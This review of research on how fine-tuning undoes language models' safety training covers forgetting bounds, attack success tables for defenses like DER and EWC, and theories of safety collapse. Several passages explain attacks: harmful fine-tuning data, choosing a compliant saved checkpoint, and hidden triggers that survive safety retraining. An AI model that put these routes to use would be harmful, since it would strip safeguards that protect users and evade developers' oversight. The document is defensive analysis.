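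In nonlinear models, two compatible tasks can be enough for catastrophic forgetting. Schliserman and colleagues show this with a four-parameter network, and point out that forgetting in linear models is catastrophic only as the number of tasks goes to infinity. They measured the network's errors with the hinge loss, which is 1 when the output is zero and falls to 0 when the model is right by a sufficient margin. Whatever the order of the tasks, the loss on at least one of the two was 1.5 or more after every stage of training.

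### Why a low average does not protect one task

The best bounds for random orderings guarantee that expected forgetting becomes very small in a long sequence of tasks, which seems reassuring for safety training. Schliserman and Koren prove that expected forgetting after k jointly solvable regression tasks is at most 10/k if the model starts at distance 1 from a joint solution. For 1,000 tasks, the expected average loss is at most 0.01.

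But forgetting is an average over the k tasks, so multiplying by k shows only that their losses add up to at most 10. This doesn't constrain a single task, whose loss can't exceed 1 anyway. In Schliserman and Koren's version, the loss is half the squared distance to a task's solutions, so a single loss can't exceed 1/2. Their bound on the average therefore allows 20 tasks, possibly including safety, to be completely forgotten, however long the sequence is.

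A random ordering does protect an individual task if the model comes back to it often enough. In the units of the 2022 paper, Schliserman and Koren's bound on the expected loss after k stages is 9/k, averaged over the whole collection of T tasks. Losses are never negative, so the loss on any one task is at most T times that average, or

9T/k.

The model trains on each task k/T times on average, so the bound is 9 divided by that number. It falls below 1 only if the model visits safety training more than nine times on average. With the smaller constant that Dereziński and Dong proved, about three visits are enough. When a developer does all the safety training first and a customer fine-tunes the model afterwards, the model visits safety training only once.

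Nair and colleagues measure forgetting separately for each task, as the gap between the model's loss and the lowest loss any parameters could achieve, and then take an average. A provider could use the individual figures to limit the safety loss and, within that limit, make performance on the customer's task as good as possible. Schliserman and colleagues' convergence result for deep networks bounds the loss on the worst task instead of the average, so it would cover safety training too. It applies only if all the tasks have a joint solution and the model starts close to one.

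### Stopping early and protective training methods

Real fine-tuning usually stops before convergence, which could limit the damage. In the bound that Zheng and colleagues proved, every term except gradient alignment shrinks with fewer or smaller training steps.

If the new task opposes the old one, however, the model's answers can reverse long before training converges. For example, a model might have one parameter that starts at 1, the safe answer, and moves 10% of the remaining distance toward −1 at each step. It takes 44 steps to cover 99% of the distance, but the model's output changes sign at the seventh. If the sign determines whether the model refuses, stopping halfway through training won't preserve the refusal.

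The provider of a hosted service can limit the number of training steps, but the customer may also have some choice. OpenAI saves a copy of the model after each pass through the data and makes the last three available, so that customers can avoid a version that has merely memorized its examples. An attacker could use the same feature to choose a copy that complies with harmful requests but hasn't lost other skills.

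For language models, convergence is an idealization, because the logarithmic loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain and never reaches zero. Schliserman and colleagues handle this by adding a small penalty on moving the parameters, fixing the number of stages, and then letting the penalty's strength shrink to zero, a limit that no actual fine-tuning run reaches.

Plain gradient descent is the assumption a provider can most easily change. Alssum and colleagues tested six methods that protect earlier learning. One, Dark Experience Replay, stores some of the safety prompts with the safe model's raw scores for the possible next tokens, then penalizes the model during fine-tuning for departing from those scores. Such methods can't remove a conflict, but they let the provider leave most of the loss on the customer's harmful examples. But A-GEM, a more efficient version of GEM, preserved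 safety less well when the customer's data included harmful examples. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to the contradiction between the safety and fine-tuning objectives.

### Attacking without the safety data

An attacker usually can't see the developer's safety data. In a large linear model, this would protect the safety training well if the data lay in random directions, but harmful requests have much in common, so their directions are probably not random.

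In another experiment that Stanford HAI described, researchers spent $0.20 to fine-tune a model through OpenAI's service. The model became more willing to help with a wide range of harmful tasks it had not been trained on, including requests for bomb-building instructions and malware code. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had broadly removed the model's safety guardrails instead of teaching it new behaviors one by one.

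The kernel formula would explain this if different harmful requests have similar gradients. An attacker could then use only a few requests of the same general kind to reverse refusals on prompts in the safety data, without knowing those prompts.

### Hidden triggers and retraining on safety last

Two tasks conflict only if they require different answers to the same input. A model could refuse a harmful request in ordinary use and comply with it when the prompt also contains a certain phrase. The prompt with the phrase is a different input, so one model can satisfy both tasks.

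This weakens the claim that an attack must cause forgetting, but it doesn't make the model safe. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a fine-tuned model may look completely harmless in testing and reveal dangerous capabilities only under conditions that the attacker knows. The training data may look innocuous too. The loss on the developer's safety data could then stay near zero, and a theorem guaranteeing low forgetting could hold even though the attack succeeded.

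Hidden triggers also limit what a provider can achieve by retraining on safety last. Retraining does work against data that openly contradicts the safety training, because the model ends up fitting whatever it learned last, which is also why the attack worked. The customer's legitimate task may suffer a little, because it is now the earlier task.

But training changes a model only to the extent that the model makes errors on the training data. If the model already refuses every prompt in the safety data, retraining on that data corrects almost nothing, and the triggered behavior survives. In the linear theory, the parameters would not move at all. The provider could add safety examples in many other contexts, but without knowing the trigger, it can't be sure that any of them contain it.

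If the attack changed the model's answers to ordinary prompts, retraining also affects its answers to triggered prompts, but perhaps not enough. Suppose an ordinary prompt and its triggered version both have a refusal score of −1, and the gradients of the two scores have length 1 and a similarity of 0.3. Raising the ordinary score to 1 raises the triggered score by only 0.6, to −0.4, so the model still tends to comply when the trigger is present.

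Once a model's weights are published, the developer can't ensure that its own training comes last, because it doesn't control the copies other people have downloaded. It can release a safer version, but an attacker can keep using the old one or fine-tune the new one.

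## What fine-tuning experiments show about the loss of safety behavior

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can undo a language model's safety training even when nobody intends it to. According to Bach and colleagues, Qi's team found that as few as 10 training examples could compromise safety. Harmless general instruction data, such as the public Alpaca dataset, also weakened the models' refusals. Qi and colleagues likened the damage from harmless data to catastrophic forgetting. Alssum and colleagues treated it as forgetting and tested whether methods designed to prevent forgetting would also protect safety.

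### Six continual-learning methods

Alssum and colleagues first trained the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 on 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 5,000 arithmetic problems, 5,000 sentences from film reviews or 10,000 programming exercises. They mainly measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with, averaged over three public test sets.

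They compared ordinary fine-tuning with six methods:

- Dark Experience Replay (DER) penalizes changes in the model's raw scores on stored safety prompts.
- Refresh Learning replays stored safety examples and adds a small "unlearning" step before each update.
- A-GEM removes the part of each update that would raise the loss on stored safety examples.
- Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to the parameters that matter most for safety.
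- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalizes changes in the last hidden layer on the customer's own data, so it needs no stored examples.
- MagMax merges the models after training, keeping the larger of the two changes to each parameter.

The table shows attack success rates after fine-tuning on harmless data.

| Method | Arithmetic | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
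| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% |

The three methods that store safety examples worked best, with a memory only 5% the size of the customer's dataset, but they lowered arithmetic accuracy from 24.8% to about 22%. EWC protected safety poorly on arithmetic and more than halved the model's score on programming. Bach and colleagues also got mixed results with EWC when they fine-tuned models on four harmless tasks in a row. EWC cut the average attack success rate from 36.7% to 17.4% on Qwen 2.5, but only from 44.2% to 40.2% on Llama 3.1. On a second set of harmful requests, Llama 3.1 did slightly worse with EWC than without it.

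Alssum and colleagues then replaced part of the customer's data with harmful requests and compliant answers. They tested only three of the six methods this way: DER, LwF and A-GEM. Ordinary fine-tuning on film reviews had been almost harmless before, but with 10% harmful data its attack success rate was 78.3%. A-GEM's rates rose to between 6.8% and 16.6%, depending on the task. The researchers report results for larger shares of harmful data only on arithmetic, and only for DER, LwF and Lisa, an earlier defense that also uses safety data during fine-tuning.

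| Harmful share | Ordinary fine-tuning | DER | LwF | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.0% | 0.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 76.7% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 83.3% | 3.5% | 55.6% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 84.8% | 4.8% | 59.9% | 7.1% |

LwF seems to fail suddenly as the share of harmful data rises from 10% to 20%, but the published rates for 10% could be a copying error. They are identical to its main results for harmless data on all three tasks (2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%). If they are wrong, LwF may have started to fail at a lower share.

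DER left most of the loss on the harmful examples in place, as the provider wants, but it also made the model refuse up to 16.1% of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with at most 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

There is less evidence for other models. On Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B, Alssum and colleagues tested only DER, LwF and Lisa, and only on arithmetic. DER reduced the attack success rate from 83.7% to 7.1% on Mistral and from 78.8% to 4.0% on Gemma.

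Alssum and colleagues tested every defense against the same kind of harmful examples, so the attacker did not adapt to each one. These examples never made up more than 30% of the data, and none of the tests used hidden triggers. The results therefore show how well each defense resists one fixed attack, which may be much weaker than the worst attack against that defense.

Results for a defense can also depend on the model. With SafeLoRA, which projects weight updates onto directions associated with safety, attack success rates ranged from 24.4% to 72.4% in the tests with 10% harmful data. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that SafeLoRA made Llama models safer but less capable, and made one Qwen model fine-tuned on science questions markedly less safe.

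### Several stages in different orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested all six orders of three harmless tasks: completing code, summarizing German texts and answering science questions. They fine-tuned the released chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 5,000 examples per task. The table gives the final attack success rates.

| Order of tasks | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 5.8% |
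| Code, summaries, science | 76.2% | 43.3% |
| Summaries, code, science | 74.6% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, summaries | 73.8% | 33.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5% | 27.9% |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1% | 24.6% |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9% | 19.6% |

Both models ended up least safe when science was the last fine-tuning task. On Llama 3, science raised the attack success rate by 5 points when it came first, but by 13 and 22 points when it came last. Code raised the rate when it came first, but lowered it in all four sequences where it came last. In one Mistral sequence, training on code lowered the rate from 72.9% to 57.9% without any safety data. A harmless task can therefore undo some of the damage from earlier ones, although no order brought either model back to its starting level.

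The test set had 240 requests, so each figure has a margin of error of up to about 6 points. Most sequences were also trained only once. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the Mistral runs with another random seed, training on science last was again the worst and training on code last was again the best, but their averages differed by only 8 points.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested SafeAnchor, the defense they describe, on six orders of its fine-tuning domains. Bach and colleagues report that their defense, which leaves out training examples with large gradients, works across several task orders. Both groups used only harmless tasks, so their results don't show how much an attacker could gain by choosing the order of several harmful stages.

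Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also compared two ways of using stored safety examples. One trains the model on written refusals to harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. The other, DER, is meant to preserve the original model's scores. The table shows averages over three task orders. "Over-refusal" is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

| Replay method | Mistral attack success | Mistral over-refusal | Llama 3 attack success | Llama 3 over-refusal |
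|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Written answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| DER | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

DER mostly preserves whatever the model did before. It left Mistral complying with nearly half of the harmful requests because Mistral had done so from the start. Alssum and colleagues got much lower compliance rates with DER, but their model had just been trained on thousands of refusals. Scores on the three ordinary tasks were similar with and without replay, so a provider that checked only those scores would miss the large differences in safety and over-refusal.

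### Similarity between safety data and fine-tuning data

Some harmless datasets damage safety much more than others. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) attribute part of this to similarity between the fine-tuning data and the original safety data. They passed each example through a model without safety training and recorded the model's hidden state at the last token of the answer. They counted two examples as similar if the angle between their hidden states was small. Because the hidden state depends on both the request and the answer, the measure mixes similarity of inputs with similarity of outputs.

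They then trained Llama 2 base models on general instruction data and different safety datasets. For each fine-tuning task, they selected the 5,000 safety examples most similar to it and the 5,000 least similar. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on a test of harmful requests.

| Fine-tuning data | 7B, most similar | 7B, least similar | 13B, most similar | 13B, least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
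| None | 7.0 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 10.3 |
| 100 harmless requests for lists | 74.3 | 71.7 | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| 100 harmful examples | 67.0 | 69.7 | 80.7 | 76.3 |
| Alpaca | 44.7 | 39.7 | 52.8 | 48.7 |
| Dialogue summaries | 39.0 | 35.7 | 80.3 | 70.0 |

Safety data similar to the fine-tuning data usually gave worse results than dissimilar data, but most of the gaps were only 3 to 5 points. The largest gap, 10.3 points, was for the 13-billion-parameter model, where the similar and dissimilar groups already differed by an average of 6.3 points before fine-tuning. On the smaller model, similar safety data gave better results when the fine-tuning examples were harmful. The choice of fine-tuning data mattered far more than its similarity to the safety data. Fine-tuning the smaller model on a hundred harmless requests for lists damaged its safety more than fine-tuning it on a hundred harmful examples.

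Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, use "similarity" differently, to mean how closely a substitute safety dataset resembles the original. A provider fine-tuning someone else's model may not have the original safety data and may have to use a substitute, and the more similar it is, the better. They treat prompts shared between the safety data and the customer's data separately, as "context overlap".

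Their first two theorems concern a provider that minimizes

customer loss + λ · (loss on the substitute safety data).

The safety gap is the model's average loss on the original safety data minus the lowest possible loss. Theorem 1 bounds this gap by a term proportional to 1/λ plus terms for how much the substitute data differs from the original in prompts and answers, so a large λ can't correct for poor substitute data.

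Theorem 2 bounds the corresponding gap on the customer's task by

λ · Σ D(x) · KL(safe answers to x ‖ customer's answers to x),

where the sum covers only prompts that appear in both datasets. D(x) is the frequency of prompt x in the substitute safety data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero if the two datasets answer a prompt in the same way and grows as their answers diverge. For example, suppose a tenth of the safety prompts also appear in the customer's data. If the safe answer to each is a refusal 99% of the time, and the customer's answer is a refusal 1% of the time, the divergence is about 4.5. With λ = 1, the bound is 0.45.

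The bound is zero if no prompt appears in both datasets, however similar the prompts are. The proof compares the trained model with one that gives the customer's answers on the customer's prompts and safe answers on all others, so it assumes that such a model exists and that training finds the best solution. A model that generalizes from one harmful request to another may not behave this way. The theorems also give only upper limits on the two gaps, so they don't prove that a trade-off is unavoidable.

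The other two theorems concern a provider that instead keeps the parameters within a distance r of the safe model. Theorem 3 says that the safety gap grows by at most L · r, where L limits how steeply the safety loss can change nearby. Theorem 4 says that the customer's loss falls by at least

‖g‖² / (2M),

where g is the gradient of the customer's loss at the start and M limits how fast that gradient changes. With L = 3, M = 10 and a gradient of length 2, a distance of 0.2 guarantees an improvement of 0.2 on the customer's task and allows a safety loss of up to 0.6. The proof of Theorem 4 takes a step of length ‖g‖/M, so it works only if r is at least that large, a condition missing from the theorem.

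Chen and colleagues tested their predictions on Llama 2, using general instruction data in place of safety data. Substitute data worked better when its answers came from the same model as the original data's answers than when it had the same prompts but another model's answers. The trade-off was mildest when the customer's task was programming, which shared few prompts with the general instructions. The researchers didn't test whether the models complied with harmful requests.

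### The fourth-power law

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, try to explain why harmless fine-tuning damages safety. This damage is surprising if only a few directions in parameter space matter for safety, because an unrelated task should rarely disturb them.

They measure safety by how likely the model is to give the ideal responses. If the model starts at an optimum, the safety loss after a small parameter change Δθ is approximately

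½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which here describes the curvature of the safety loss. Their baseline is an update of length η in a random direction. For a model with n parameters, its expected safety loss is η² · tr F/(2n). Suppose a model has a million parameters, with curvature 100 in ten directions and 0 in all the others. A random update of length 1 then causes an average loss of 0.0005, compared with 50 for an update of the same length entirely within those ten directions.

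Fine-tuning updates are not random, however, and Springer and colleagues argue that even an update that starts in a harmless direction can turn toward the sensitive ones. They call the situation in which this happens the Alignment Instability Condition. It has three parts:

1. The curvature of the safety loss is concentrated in a few directions.
2. The first fine-tuning update has almost no component in those directions.
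3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path of training toward them.

To see how the third part works, let training follow the gradient g of the fine-tuning loss in very small steps. After time t, the parameters have moved by

−t · g + (t²/2) · Hg + smaller terms,

where H is the curvature matrix of the fine-tuning loss and g and H are measured at the start. If g has no component in the sensitive directions but Hg does, the movement in those directions grows as t². The safety loss grows as the square of this movement, which gives t⁴.

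For example, a model might have two parameters, u and s, that both start at 0. The safety loss is 4s², so it depends only on s. The fine-tuning loss is −u + us. Its gradient along s is zero at first, so training changes only u. But as u grows, the term us pushes s down, and after training time t, s is approximately −t²/2. The safety loss is then about t⁴, which is 0.0001 at t = 0.1, 0.0016 at t = 0.2 and 0.026 at t = 0.4. Doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by about 16, which could look like a sudden collapse in safety.

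If the initial update already points partly along the sensitive directions, safety loss grows as t² instead of t⁴, which is faster at first. Springer and colleagues say this happens when a task directly changes safety behavior, as an attacker's task would. The fourth-power law therefore mainly describes accidental damage.

The general proof has a gap. It ignores an error of order t³ in its approximation of the safety loss, which can be larger than t⁴ when t is small. The example avoids this problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic, but the general proof would need to show that the cubic error doesn't cancel the predicted loss.

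### Is the loss of safety inevitable?

Springer and colleagues describe the loss of safety as structurally inevitable under their condition. This depends on the starting model giving exactly the ideal responses for every safety skill, which real models don't do. For example, the released version of Mistral 7B complied with 52.1% of the harmful requests that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested before any fine-tuning. If the model isn't at an optimum, the loss function for safety has a slope, and a small update can lower the loss as well as raise it.

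An appendix replaces this assumption with a weaker one, that the safety loss rises at least as fast as the quadratic formula predicts, apart from a cubic error. The model no longer has to be perfect, but it still has to be at a local optimum. Otherwise, a small step in some direction could reduce the loss in proportion to the step's size, and the loss would fall below what the assumption allows.

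The law also doesn't rule out defenses that act throughout training. In the two-parameter example, a provider could remove the s component from every update, and s would never change. Springer and colleagues object that the sensitive directions can rotate during training, so a defense would have to track them.

Their experiments test only part of the theory. They fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets and had another model score the responses to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). The table shows the average scores for four of the datasets.

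| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3, LoRA | Qwen3, full | Llama 3.2, LoRA | Llama 3.2, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| Arithmetic | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Springer and colleagues state that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but Llama 3.2 was no more harmful after LoRA training on summaries or arithmetic. Some fine-tuning therefore leaves safety intact. This doesn't refute the theorem, since those runs may not have met its conditions.

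Springer and colleagues confirmed the first part of their condition, that the curvature of the safety loss is concentrated in a few directions. They also calculated an "overlap score", the quadratic formula applied to the actual change in weights. The score separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones with full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA. It can be calculated only after a model has been fine-tuned. Unlike Peng and colleagues' alignment measure, it isn't divided by the size of the update, so a large update can score highly without pointing toward the sensitive directions. They didn't measure whether curvature bent the path of training, or whether the safety loss grew as the fourth power of time.

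### Harmless data with little gradient conflict

Another explanation is that a few examples in a harmless dataset push the model in the same direction as harmful data would. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, call this gradient conflict. Even an arithmetic problem can have a gradient that conflicts with safety, so the examples don't have to contradict the answers in the safety data.

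Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples, chosen at random or for having the least conflict according to two earlier selection methods. Some of the models had received extra safety training. The table shows attack success rates.

| Extra safety examples | Before fine-tuning | Random 100 | Least conflict, method 1 | Least conflict, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
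| 256 | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that conflicting examples are sufficient but not necessary for the loss of safety. They call the damage from low-conflict and random data comparable, but this understates the effect of choosing low-conflict examples, which lowered the rate by as much as 29 points. The selection methods only rank examples against each other, so the chosen examples may still have had some conflict. Still, a provider that removed the most conflicting examples would not have kept these models safe.

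The fine-tuning also did unusually heavy damage to the model's general performance. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered the released model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. With 5,000 examples, the score fell to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the loss of safety behavior may therefore reflect general damage to the model. With LoRA, 100 examples left the MMLU score almost unchanged and the attack success rate at 2.4%, but 5,000 examples raised the attack success rate to 44.8%.

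Guo and colleagues agree with Springer and colleagues that safety depends on a few directions, but disagree about how sharp those directions are. They found that safety training reduced the largest curvature about 100-fold in most layers. Harmless fine-tuning then raised it 11-fold in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for a model trained on science questions.

Part of this pattern may come from the curvature estimate, which uses squared gradients on the desired refusals. These gradients shrink as a model becomes more certain to refuse. In a simple yes-or-no model, raising the probability of refusal from 50% to 95% makes the squared gradient 100 times smaller. The later rise in curvature could therefore be a result of lost refusals as well as a cause. This doesn't explain why curvature rose only in the last layers.

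One study proposes that fine-tuning leaves the model able to recognize harmful requests but disrupts the step that turns recognition into refusal. As evidence, it reports that copying the last layer's internal state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one closed 96.9% of the gap between their preferences for refusing. But the model calculates its next token directly from that state, so copying it would have this effect almost regardless of where the damage was.

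How easily the models recovered is better evidence. Without any training, starting each answer with a refusal phrase cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Guo and colleagues tested this recovery only after harmless fine-tuning, which did not train the model to comply with harmful requests.
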